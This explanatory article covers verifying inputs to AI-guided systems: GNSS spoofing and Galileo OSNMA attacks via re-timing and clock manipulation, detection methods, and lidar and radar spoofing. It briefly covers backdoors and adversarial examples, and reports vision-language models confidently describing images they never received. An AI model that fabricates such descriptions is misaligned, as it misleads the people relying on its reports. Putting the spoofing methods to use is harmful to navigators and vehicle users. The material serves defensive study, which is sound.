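# Input verification for AI systems: detecting spoofed sensors, manipulated images and false identification signals

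## What does it mean to verify an input before an AI system acts on it?

Input verification means checking that an input, such as a position fix, a camera frame or a radio message, is what it appears to be before an AI system acts on it. It is needed wherever a machine steers, tracks or aims using measurements that no person looks at first. For example, a drone computes its position from satellite signals, a harbour system plots ships from the positions they broadcast, and a targeting program draws boxes around vehicles in a video feed. An opponent who can falsify these measurements does not need to alter the software, because correct software will compute a wrong answer from a false input.

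Most learning methods were developed in settings without an intelligent adversary. Alhajjar (2022) warned NATO readers in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the techniques behind modern image recognition were not designed to compete with one. The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that armies most want to send machines into ground the enemy controls, where the enemy has the time and the means to arrange what the machines will sense. Civilian traffic is also exposed to spoofing, which means supplying a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a genuine one. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) analysed broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels. It identified 31 persistent areas of abnormal GPS activity, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of large-area spoofing, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a summary by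 RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

### From the scene to the model

A hypothetical drone patrols a coast. It navigates using global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo. It observes its surroundings with a camera and lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to build a 3D point cloud. It also receives AIS, the radio signals ships use to broadcast their identity and position. A learned model uses these inputs to choose which boat, if any, the drone should follow.

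Each input starts with a physical scene, which can be falsified before any equipment is involved. If a smuggler paints another ship's name on the hull, every later stage works correctly but passes on the false name.

The next thing to verify is the signal that travels between the scene and the drone. Satellite signals are especially vulnerable because their format is public and they typically reach the antenna weaker than the receiver's own thermal noise. In *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) write the received signal as r(t) = x(t) + xˢ(t) + η(t), where x(t) is the genuine satellite signals, xˢ(t) is the forged ones and η(t) is noise. The forged part has the same structure as the genuine part, but the spoofer sets its power, delay, frequency and phase. Because the receiver converts delay into distance, a spoofer who sets the delays can control the position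 it calculates. Receivers can also be misled by accident. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, somebody failed to terminate a signal simulator properly, and numerous phones within about ten metres locked on to it and reported the wrong date or time.

The sensor itself is the third place where a falsehood can enter. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), divide a modern sensor into a transducer, which turns a physical stimulus into a voltage; the circuits that amplify, filter and digitise that voltage; a communication interface; and a power supply. All of these can respond to signals they were not designed to receive. Sound near a gyroscope's resonant frequency produces a false reading of rotation, and a modulated laser beam aimed at a microphone makes it register speech. Researchers call such routes out-of-band. *Taxonomy and Challenges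 of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) excludes audible sound played to a microphone and visible light shone at a camera from this class, because in those cases the attacker manipulates the property the sensor is meant to measure. A better filter may keep ultrasound out of a microphone, but no filter can remove a forged signal of the kind the sensor is designed to receive. *Sensor Security* (2022) states more generally that sensors cannot distinguish a legitimate analogue input from a fake one.

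An attacker can tamper with data after it leaves the sensor, either on the data link or in storage. Readings travel over a cable inside the drone and by radio to a ground station, and an intruder on either path can alter a message, insert one, or resend an old one. While video waits in storage for analysis, someone can edit a frame, change its recorded time and place, or swap the whole file. Analysts therefore want an image's provenance, the record of which device or program made it and what anyone has done to it since. Finally, the model can misread an input that arrived intact.

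A false sensor reading can cause larger errors as it passes from one module to the next. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, traces how this happens. In one case, an attacker fires timed laser pulses so that a car's lidar registers a vehicle that does not exist. Placing the false vehicle within five metres of the car is difficult with modern lidars, but placing it at medium range is easier. If it persists over several frames, the tracking software assigns it a path, the prediction software extends the path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes hard. False satellite signals can also distort what the lidar appears to show, because vehicles use their GNSS position to correct the lidar's point cloud for their own motion. The patrol drone faces another risk of this kind. The position in a ship's AIS broadcast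 comes from the ship's own GPS receiver, so a single spoofer on the shore could mislead both the drone and the boat it is following.

### Sender, integrity, freshness and truth

Verifying an input can mean checking who sent it, whether anyone changed it, whether it is recent, or whether it is true. People often call an input "verified" without saying which of these they mean.

Authentication uses cryptography to check who sent a message and whether it has been changed. The sender computes a tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the tag against the message. Changing a single bit makes the check fail. But an attacker can copy a message with its tag and transmit it again, either later (a replay) or immediately from another place (a relay). A time stamp or counter inside the protected part of the message exposes most replays. Relays are harder to detect because the delay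 is so short, but even a short delay can cause large errors in satellite navigation because radio travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. Lateness is also not a reliable sign of a relay. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) describes relays that make a signal appear to arrive earlier than it otherwise would have.

An input can come from the right source, unaltered and recent, and still be false. In May 2025, the navigation system of the container ship MSC Antonia began to show false positions in the Red Sea. To the navigators, the ship seemed to have jumped hundreds of miles south, writes Anna Raymaker of Georgia Tech (2026). The crew became disoriented, the ship ran aground, and the salvage took more than five weeks. If AIS transmitters signed every broadcast, a signed report of that position would still have been wrong by hundreds of miles, even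 though it came from the right ship, unaltered and seconds old.

The drone's other inputs can fail in the same way. A camera with a secure chip can sign a frame that shows a decoy boat. A lidar can sign a point cloud that includes points from an attacker's laser, since the signature covers whatever the sensor outputs. Even without an attacker, a badly calibrated altimeter sends readings that are authentic, intact and current but false.

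"True" can also mean more than one thing. Xiao and colleagues define a sensor's integrity as a measurement that correctly reflects the physical quantity, according to the sensor's design. This requires more than an unaltered message, though the camera pointed at the decoy still meets the definition because it recorded the light correctly. But the drone's model acts on the larger claim that a boat of a certain kind is at a certain place. To test that claim, the system must check the message against the physical behaviour of the signal, a second source, or a prediction from earlier data. A broadcast from an unknown transmitter may be accurate even without a signature, so a missing signature does not show that the message is false.

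### What spoofing is not

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable. Its effects on an aircraft are typically immediate and noticeable, whereas crews may be slow to detect spoofing, so *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, rates spoofing the greater safety risk. Crews have difficulty telling the two apart because no cockpit alert indicates which is happening and their side effects overlap. Either can set off false "pull up" warnings at cruising height or corrupt ADS-B, the broadcasts in which aircraft state their identity and position. An attacker may also jam the receiver first, so that it loses the real satellites, and then send it forged signals. Instruments can distinguish the two better than crews can. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost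 COTS Receivers*, Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025) used low-cost commercial receivers to separate normal, jammed and spoofed conditions by plotting signal quality against total received power.

Sensor faults can look much like attacks. Mariners whom Raymaker and colleagues interviewed described GPS positions that were wrong or briefly vanished, and found it hard to say whether the equipment had failed or someone had interfered. The difference matters a great deal when designing checks. Engineers have long found it reassuring when two separate sensors agree, because faults in both will rarely produce the same wrong answer, but an attacker can arrange for them to agree.

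Two further problems, data poisoning and adversarial examples, concern the model. Data poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the model learns. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters or builds after training so that the model misreads it. An alteration confined to one area, such as a sticker, is called an adversarial patch. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, makes the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Checking live inputs does not undo poisoning, but it might help against one variety, the backdoor, in which the attacker trains the model to err on a certain pattern and must then place that pattern in a live input. Adversarial examples differ from spoofing in that the measurement can be accurate, as when a camera correctly records stickers on a road sign.

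### The attacker

What an attacker can achieve depends on knowledge, access, equipment and position. NIST grades knowledge from white-box, where the attacker fully knows the model and its training data, through grey-box, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed assume that the attacker cannot touch the sensor and has to judge success from outside, by an indicator light or a change in behaviour. The attacks use ordinary equipment, namely signal generators, amplifiers, loudspeakers, lasers and antennas. Position is often the hardest requirement. A false satellite signal can cover a whole bay from the shore, but an attacker targeting the drone's lidar has to keep a beam on a small moving aircraft, and acoustic attacks on motion sensors need close range and careful alignment.

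Published attacks sometimes assume too capable an attacker. Zhang and colleagues question one that tunes false GPS signals using the victim's own lidar image, because a remote attacker is unlikely to have that image. Published defences, by contrast, have been tested against attackers who were too weak. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound until stronger attacks broke them, and it asks researchers to test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the check and designs the attack to pass it. Real attackers may not need to be sophisticated. In a study NIST recounts, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

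### Detection and false alarms

Many checks produce a number, and somebody has to choose the value at which it triggers an alarm. Suppose a drone compares each satellite position with the one it predicted from its own speed and heading. The difference is the residual. Suppose also that residuals from genuine signals, measured along one axis, are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that the check rejects, and the detection rate is the share of false inputs that it catches.

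| Alarm when the residual exceeds | False alarm rate | Detection rate, position shifted 15 m | Detection rate, position shifted 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 13.4% | 93.3% | 31.5% |
| 10 m | 4.6% | 84.1% | 16.0% |
| 15 m | 0.3% | 50.0% | 2.3% |

Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. Only a better measurement improves both. With a scatter of 2.5 metres, a threshold of 7.5 metres would catch 99.9% of the 15-metre shifts at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. At one check per second, even that rate produces about ten false alarms an hour. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare attacks are.

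The last column shows results for an adaptive attacker, who knows the threshold and shifts the reported position by 5 metres at a time. If the drone predicts each new position from the last one it accepted, the errors add up while each residual stays small. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate and a description of the attack tested.

### Why the model needs an outside check

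Experiments with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, suggest that even a capable model may not notice a bad input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying the images. Averaged over 20 subject areas, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, including details such as car number plates. With the extra instructions common in evaluations, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. Test scores would not have revealed the problem either, since the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six standard benchmarks without any images. If a drone's camera feed failed, its model could therefore keep producing plausible descriptions of the harbour.

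The cause may be training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that the training objective never covers how to respond when an image is missing or irrelevant, so the model answers as if it had inferred the image's contents from the question.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, which answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3 to 75.0% of cases. Adding a separate check reduced the rate to 7.5%. The check uses a second, fixed network to measure how well the image matches the question, and withholds the answer when the match is poor. However, it correctly classified inputs as related, unrelated, or blank or noisy only 83.5% of the time.

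The other option is to retrain the model, which again involves a trade-off between detection and false alarms. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* cut ungrounded answers from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%, depending on the model, but the retrained models also refused some valid images. They stopped inventing answers for blank images. The remaining errors occurred when the image was the wrong one but of the expected kind, as it would be if an opponent replaced the drone's video with last week's footage of the same harbour.

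## How can a receiver recognise a false satellite navigation signal?

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts a navigation message that gives its orbit and the time of transmission. It sends the message on top of its own ranging code, a pseudorandom pattern of very short pulses called chips. The receiver stores a copy of each code and slides it along the incoming signal to find the best match, which gives the arrival time.

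A signal that took 70 milliseconds to arrive has travelled about 21,000 kilometres. With a perfect clock, the receiver could find its position from three such distances. But its clock is cheap, and an error of one millisecond adds 300 kilometres to every distance. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as a fourth unknown and needs a fourth satellite. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, write the equation for satellite j as

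ρⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖ + c·b

Here x is the receiver's position, xⱼ is the position of satellite j, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. The measured distance ρⱼ is called a pseudorange because it includes that error. The receiver reads xⱼ from the navigation message and calculates ρⱼ from the signal's arrival time, and a spoofer can falsify either one.

To change the computed position, a spoofer needs a separate delay for each satellite, because delaying every signal equally changes only the clock term b. If just one signal arrives a microsecond late, its pseudorange grows by 300 metres and the position shifts in a direction that depends on where the satellites are.

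The codes and format of civil navigation signals are public, so anyone can build a receiver for them or imitate them. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of the hardware needed to imitate them below $100.

Clements, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit*, distinguish broadcast spoofing, which sends the same false signals to every receiver in a wide area, from targeted spoofing, which follows one victim and gradually draws it off its true path. Targeted spoofing is rarer because the attacker has to track the victim precisely and adjust the signals in real time. Broadcast spoofing usually makes a victim's position or time jump, which a basic check can catch. However, a receiver that detects the spoofing still has no usable position unless it can separate the genuine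 signals from the false ones.

### How Galileo authenticates its navigation message

Since 24 July 2025, the European system Galileo has offered civil users a cryptographic check called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It is the only such service in operation on any satellite navigation system, according to Wang and colleagues. OSNMA covers the orbit and timing data that Galileo broadcasts on its E1 frequency, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a guide from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service.

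Galileo authenticates its messages with a protocol called TESLA, in which the satellites send a short tag first and later reveal the key used to make it. If Galileo and its receivers instead shared one secret key, anyone who extracted it from a receiver could forge messages for all the others. A separate digital signature on every message would avoid this, but signatures are long, and OSNMA has only 40 bits to use in each two-second page of the message.

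The keys form a one-way chain. The operator starts with a random secret key, K_N, and applies a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Hashing K_N gives the next key, hashing that gives another, and so on down to the root key, K₀:

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

Galileo then releases the keys in the opposite order, starting from the root end. Someone with K₅ can compute K₄ but not K₆. The receiver verifies a digital signature on the root key using Galileo's public key, which users download from the service. It then hashes each new key repeatedly, and if a result matches the root key, that new key is genuine.

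Galileo uses a key that it has not yet released to compute a tag for a set of navigation data. The calculation also includes the satellite's identity and the Galileo time, so an attacker cannot reuse a valid tag with another satellite's data or at another time. The tags in the broadcasts that Wang and colleagues examined were 40 bits long, so a random guess has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct. Some Galileo satellites do not transmit OSNMA data, and others transmit tags for them.

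Galileo divides its message into 30-second subframes. It usually sends the navigation data in one subframe, the tag in the next, and the key in the one after that. The receiver stores the data and the tag, waits for the key, then computes the tag itself and compares the two. One type of tag uses a key that arrives another ten subframes (five minutes) later, so the receiver's clock can be less accurate.

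The clock matters because a released key is public, and anyone can use it to compute valid tags. A tag is evidence only if it arrived before Galileo released the key. The receiver therefore needs to know the time from somewhere other than the signal it is testing, and it accepts the signal only if

|t_local − t_Galileo| < B

where t_local is the time on the receiver's own clock, t_Galileo is the time stated in the signal, and B is a limit, typically 30 seconds.

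Passing the OSNMA check proves that Galileo issued the orbit and timing data and that nobody changed them, provided that the receiver's clock is right. The European Space Agency (ESA) has tested OSNMA outdoors at Jammertest, an annual event on the Norwegian island of Andøya where the authorities transmit jamming and spoofing signals so that participants can test their equipment. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA distinguished the genuine message from a maliciously modified one, but it gives no detection or false alarm rates.

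### Re-timing a genuine message

OSNMA protects xⱼ in the equation above but not ρⱼ. The tag covers only the contents of the message, while ρⱼ depends on the signal's arrival time. Galileo cannot sign that time in advance because the receiver measures it when the signal arrives.

Motallebighomi and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap. Their equipment receives the real satellite signals near the victim and retransmits them with a different delay for each satellite, leaving the message unchanged. The process takes less than 24 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for a single 20-millisecond message bit. OSNMA's clock check typically tolerates 30 seconds, so Galileo would not yet have released the key and the receiver would still accept the tag as valid.

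In tests on a commercial receiver and a software receiver, the attack used radio equipment costing less than $1,500 and moved the computed position by almost 4,000 kilometres. It also produced a false moving track, a 2.43-kilometre path around a reservoir six kilometres from the true location. An attacker with one listening station can re-time signals only from the satellites it can receive, which limits how far the false position can be from the true one. A second, networked station elsewhere on the globe would remove that limit.

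The experiment used ordinary signals and two receivers that did not check signatures, which commercial receivers in 2022 could not yet do. It therefore shows that re-timing is fast enough and that it shifts the receiver's position fix, but not that the attack would pass OSNMA. That remains an inference, though a strong one if the check looks only at the message, because re-timing leaves the message unchanged. The attack also depends on the receiver making no physical checks on the signal.

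### Falsifying the receiver's clock

Wang and colleagues attacked receivers that run OSNMA by manipulating their clocks. The clock check only tests whether the receiver's time agrees with the time in the signal, so it passes if an attacker sets the receiver's clock back to match an old signal. Attackers can do this because many receivers get the time from internet servers over a protocol without strong authentication, or from a host computer that may be poorly protected.

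When its clock had not been tampered with, a commercial Septentrio receiver did not start OSNMA if the team replayed signals more than 30 seconds old. After the team altered the clock, the receiver accepted a recording about 150 seconds old and showed a difference of only 0.061 seconds between its clock and the signal. A u-blox receiver accepted a recording more than two days old.

A replay can only make the victim's receiver report the place where the attacker made the recording. The team also forged signals for positions they chose, using keys that Galileo had already released. All Galileo satellites share one key chain, so a released key is enough to forge messages from any of them. At each of four places around the world, the u-blox receiver reported an authenticated position within ten metres of the intended altitude. The forged time must be in the past, because nobody outside Galileo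 has the future keys. In a third test, a pair of software receivers accepted forged signals on two frequencies for an hour, with mean horizontal errors of about 0.6 metres on each.

The attacker therefore has to tamper with the clock as well as transmit. In these tests, even at the highest power setting, the forgery worked reliably only up to four metres from the target receiver and never beyond six, although stronger equipment would extend this range.

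Most of the remedies concern the clock. Wang and colleagues recommend network time with cryptographic authentication, protected commands for setting the time, and a receiver that rejects implausible backward jumps and switches OSNMA off when it cannot trust its time source. A receiver can also rely on its own internal clock. If the clock drifts by t_error seconds a day and the limit on its error is B seconds, it stays within the limit for about B/t_error days. A clock that drifts half a second a day would stay within a 15-second limit for about a month, so a patrol drone could set its clock from a trusted source at base and ignore every other time source in flight. A smaller B restricts an attacker more but requires more frequent calibration.

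A trusted clock lets a receiver reject old recordings and forgeries made with released keys, but it does not stop an attacker from shifting the timing of live signals by up to a few milliseconds. To detect that, the receiver needs evidence about when the signals arrived.

### Marking the ranging code

One way to get that evidence is to keep part of the ranging code secret until after the signal has arrived. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) designed Chimera, short for Chips Message Robust Authentication, to do this for GPS. Chimera signs the navigation message, as OSNMA does, but also replaces some chips in the ranging code with secret markers at secret positions. The receiver records the signal and, when the key arrives, works out what the markers should have been and looks for them in the recording.

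A spoofer who builds a signal from the public code will get the markers wrong. Copying the markers off the air is also hard, because a chip lasts only about a microsecond and arrives buried in noise. The re-timing attack read message bits, which last long enough for a receiver to add up their energy. Motallebighomi and colleagues count Chimera among the schemes their attack threatens, but they ran it on conventional signals, and a copy rebuilt from message bits and the public code would lack the markers.

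Chimera detects a false signal only after a delay, because the receiver has to wait for a key. A receiver with a separate data link can get a key about every six seconds. One that relies on the navigation message for the key needs about three minutes, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time.

Chimera is still experimental. AFRL published an interface specification in 2024, and its *Navigation Technology Satellite* describes plans to test the scheme on the NTS-3 satellite. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the launch slipped from 2022 to August 2025 and that the satellite would then run around 100 experiments over the following year. As of early December 2026, no results from testing Chimera in orbit appear to be public. It is also unclear when ordinary GPS satellites might carry Chimera. Albon (2025) reported in *Launch delays hamper near-term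 impact of GPS experimentation program* that the US Space Force was still considering how to bring NTS-3 technology into GPS production.

Other systems have moved faster. *World's First Authenticated Satellite Pseudorange from Orbit* (2025) describes a secret watermark in the ranging signal of the Pulsar-0 satellite. The measurements from orbit matched the mathematical predictions, and the check also worked when the researchers injected spoofed signals. They calculate at least 32 bits of security, meaning a guess would have at most about a one in four billion chance of succeeding.

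Galileo is preparing a Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts a ranging signal. On 16 September 2026, five operational satellites transmitted it for two hours, and receivers at Jammertest and in the Netherlands computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) says the signal remained reliable under the test conditions. The service still needs validation in 2027 before it becomes operational.

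Secret chips do not prevent every relay, because an attacker can record the whole radio band, secret chips included, and rebroadcast it. The relay delays all the satellite signals equally, so the receiver computes the position of the attacker's antenna and a time that is slightly late. The receiver can detect this only with an accurate clock or a physical check.

### Power, peaks and clock drift

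Physical checks search the signal for traces of a second transmitter. They don't require the satellites to transmit anything extra, so they also work with GPS as it is today.

The simplest sign of a false signal is extra power. Genuine signals are so weak that a receiver's automatic gain control, which adjusts the amplification before the signal becomes digital, normally responds only to noise. Argo and colleagues explain that the gain drops quickly when somebody transmits nearby. Jamming also lowers the measured quality of each satellite signal, while a strong false signal can leave it normal. Kriezis and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. An attacker can make the drop in gain harder to detect by first aligning the false signals with the genuine ones and then raising the power gradually until the receiver follows the false ones.

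The genuine signal is still present during such a takeover, so as the false copy moves away from it, the receiver may find two matches for one satellite's code, or one distorted match. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (Elmiger, Marti and Studer, 2025) describes an earlier detector that raises an alarm when it finds several matches for the same satellite. Reflections from buildings can also produce extra matches, so the alarm threshold is harder to set in a city. An attacker can hide the genuine signal under noise, but the receiver can detect that noise as extra power.

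Spoofing can also affect the receiver's estimate of its own clock. Signals from one transmitter share a frequency shift caused by that transmitter's clock and by any relative motion between it and the receiver, and the receiver attributes this shift to its own clock. If the apparent drift changes faster than a clock of that type could, that is a sign of spoofing. Clements and colleagues use the same effect to locate spoofers from orbit. As a satellite passes over a ground-based spoofer, the apparent drift of the satellite's clock changes in a way that depends on the spoofer's location. The spoofer could disguise its location by rapidly varying its frequency, but that would make the attack trivial to detect on the ground.

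### Catching an attacker who guesses

EUSPA says that OSNMA makes Galileo signals unpredictable and therefore harder to replay. A receiver benefits only if it closely examines the unpredictable symbols as they arrive. Nobody outside Galileo can predict a new authentication tag, so an attacker who retransmits the signal without noticeable delay has to guess each unpredictable symbol at first and correct the guess once enough of the real symbol has arrived. A Galileo symbol lasts four milliseconds, and the errors from wrong guesses fall in its first microseconds.

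Seco-Granados, Gómez-Casco and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations*, tested five ways to find these errors in simulation. The best one works as follows. After the receiver has verified the message, it knows the correct value of each symbol. It measures how well the beginning of the symbol matches that value (B_beg) and how well the end does (B_end), and averages the difference over N symbols:

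R₃ = |(1/N) Σ (B_beg − B_end)|

R₃ is close to zero for genuine signals, apart from noise, and an attacker's guessing makes it larger. The table gives the number of symbols the detector needed to catch 90% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 2%, when it compared the first and last 125 microseconds of each symbol. The last column converts this into time, using Seco-Granados and colleagues' cautious assumption of 80 unpredictable symbols every 15 seconds.

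| Attacker's advantage in receiving the genuine signal | Power of the false signal at the victim | Symbols needed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal to the genuine signal | 105 | 20 s |
| 3 dB (twice the power) | Twice the genuine signal | 100 | 19 s |
| 3 dB | Equal to the genuine signal | 205–210 | 39 s |
| 5 dB (about three times the power) | Equal to the genuine signal | 380 | 71 s |

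The last case takes longest because an attacker with a better antenna sees each symbol more clearly and guesses for a shorter time. Doubling the window from 125 to 250 microseconds reduced the number of symbols from 100 to 70 in one case but increased it from 210 to 670 in another. The live service may provide unpredictable symbols faster than the simulations assumed, since the broadcasts that Wang and colleagues examined had room for six 40-bit tags per subframe, compared with eight 20-bit tags in the earlier design.

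The attacker could avoid guessing by waiting until each symbol is clear. In a case very favourable to the attacker, this takes 26 microseconds. The false signals would all arrive 26 microseconds late, and the receiver's clock would appear to jump. To hide the jump, the attacker has to add the delay slowly enough to look like ordinary clock drift. For a common type of receiver clock, stable to one part in ten million, that takes about 260 seconds, or 45 minutes with weaker reception. The detector usually needs about a minute or less, so it should find the distortion first. With a more stable clock, kept at constant temperature in a small oven, the attacker would need about a thousand times longer.

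By the same arithmetic, the 24-millisecond delay in the attack by Motallebighomi and colleagues would take nearly three days to hide. This applies only if the receiver was already following genuine signals when the attack began. A receiver switched on during the attack has no such history, and jamming a receiver for several minutes makes its clock uncertain enough to hide the smaller delay. A false alarm rate of 2% is also high for a system that repeats the test every minute. Seco-Granados and colleagues suggest combining the test with other indicators.

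### Direction of arrival

Real satellites are spread across the sky, but a single spoofer sends all its false signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can detect this because each signal reaches the antennas at slightly different phases, depending on its direction. The spoofer controls the timing, frequency and power of each false signal, but it cannot make signals from one antenna arrive from several directions.

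Elmiger and colleagues turned this into a test that works even when the receiver does not know where it is. It takes the signals in pairs. The receiver knows the satellites' orbits, and therefore the distance D between any two of them. It measures the angle θ between the two arriving signals and the difference Δ between their pseudoranges, in which the clock error cancels out. If both signals are genuine, the receiver and the two satellites form a triangle, and the distance ρ to the first satellite has to satisfy

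D² = Δ² + 2ρ(ρ − Δ)(1 − cos θ)

For each pair of satellites, the receiver solves for ρ, the distance to one of them, and checks whether the result is possible. A GPS satellite above the horizon is between about 20,000 and 27,000 kilometres away, and the test accepts anything from 18,000 to 28,000. Suppose two satellites are 22,000 kilometres apart and their pseudoranges are equal. If the signals arrive 60 degrees apart, ρ is 22,000 kilometres, which is plausible. If they arrive ten degrees apart, ρ would have to be about 126,000 kilometres, so at least one of the signals is false. After testing all the pairs, the receiver keeps the largest group of signals that are consistent with one another and discards the rest.

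Besides raising an alarm, this method lets the receiver go on navigating with the signals that remain. Elmiger and colleagues evaluated it in simulation, with eight antennas in a ring that would measure about 25 centimetres across. Without an attack, the method was as accurate as an ordinary receiver at normal noise levels, with errors of up to 30 metres in their simplified model. They report that it also mitigated various spoofing and jamming attacks. However, the simulated receiver stood still and reflections of the satellite signals were negligible, so the conditions were easier than in a harbour, where steel hulls reflect the signals.

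An attacker can respond by placing several transmitters, each in line with the satellite it imitates. Each false signal then arrives from the right direction, and a small error in its pseudorange may pass the test. To limit the damage, Elmiger and colleagues give less weight to any signal that disagrees with the position computed from the others. Keeping several transmitters in line with moving satellites, as seen from a moving drone, would be much harder than operating a single one on the shore. The receiver can also compare the satellite signals with motion sensors and other radio sources, which do not depend on them.

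### How far receivers have adopted OSNMA

By late 2026, OSNMA was well established in some professional equipment. Its first large use is in tachographs, which record how long truck and bus drivers have been driving. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Drivers have a motive to spoof their own receivers, so the attacker may have physical access to the device.

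The Service Centre also lists a timing receiver for critical infrastructure and a chip for wearables and asset trackers. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels. Septentrio and u-blox, two leading manufacturers, have put OSNMA into products for cars, drones and robots. ESA says many existing receivers need only new software, but the Service Centre does not say how many devices use the service.

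False signals are harder to detect on phones. According to Argo and colleagues, the methods that do not suit today's phones include antenna arrays, detailed monitoring of signal quality, and full message authentication across several satellite systems. Some Android phones do not pass the navigation message to software, and gain readings differ between devices. At Jammertest in September 2026, simple receivers were still easy to fool, and ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) describes map positions that vanished and reappeared in a lake or out at sea.

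Even a receiver with OSNMA often combines Galileo with GPS and other systems whose messages carry no authentication. If it averages all of them into one position, false GPS signals can still make that position wrong. It could use Galileo alone, but that leaves fewer satellites, which matters among tall buildings or steep cliffs. EUSPA plans to let OSNMA authenticate GPS navigation data as well, but the arrival times of GPS signals would still need a separate check.

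## How can lidar, radar, cameras and motion sensors detect injected signals?

Lidar and radar have an advantage over a satellite navigation receiver because they transmit the signal they later measure. They can vary it in ways an outsider cannot predict and reject any echo that does not match. Cameras and motion sensors only receive, so they need other checks.

### How an outsider adds or removes an object

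A lidar fires a laser pulse in a known direction and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The light covers the distance twice, so the object is at

d = c·t/2

A lidar echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions, and a learned detector then searches the point cloud for vehicles and people.

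A lidar's receiver accepts any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is detecting. To add a false car, an attacker times a pulse to arrive when a reflection from that car would, and repeats this for every direction the car would fill. The attacker therefore has to know when the lidar will fire. Older lidars fire in a fixed pattern, so an attacker can observe some pulses with a light sensor and predict the rest.

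An attacker can also remove a real object from the lidar's data. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes false echoes timed to appear closer than the lidar's minimum range. The lidar keeps the false echo instead of the real one, then discards it as too close to be reliable.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruder attack that works without knowledge of the firing pattern. The high-frequency removal attack fires about a million pulses a second, so at least one reaches the receiver during every measurement. Because the pulses are a microsecond apart, they move each point to a random distance between 0 and 150 metres, and the object loses its shape. In a test with real vehicles, a detector missed five cars for more than ten seconds. The effect is closer to jamming, although lidar researchers usually call it spoofing because the sensor keeps reporting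 points.

Many radars transmit continuously instead of in pulses. The frequency rises steadily during each sweep, so by the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has moved to a higher frequency. The radar calculates the delay from the difference between the two frequencies. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond and the difference is 5 megahertz, the echo took half a microsecond and the object is 75 metres away. An attacker who transmits a matching sweep with a different delay can make a false object appear at another distance, and a strong enough false signal can hide a real object.

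### Falling silent at random moments

In 2015, Shoukry and colleagues proposed PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), a check for sensors that emit their own signal. The sensor switches its emitter off at random moments but keeps its receiver on. No echo should come back during these pauses, so any signal the sensor receives then came from somewhere else. An attacker who cannot predict the pauses will transmit during some of them.

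*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) reports accurate and reliable detection in case studies on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and on eavesdropping on RFID tags. PyCRA looks for a signal while the sensor's emitter is paused, and it can also test how the signal falls when the emitter stops. A model of the sensor predicts the fall, and a chi-square test adds up the squared differences between the predicted and measured signals. This is meant to catch an attacker who stops transmitting slightly too late.

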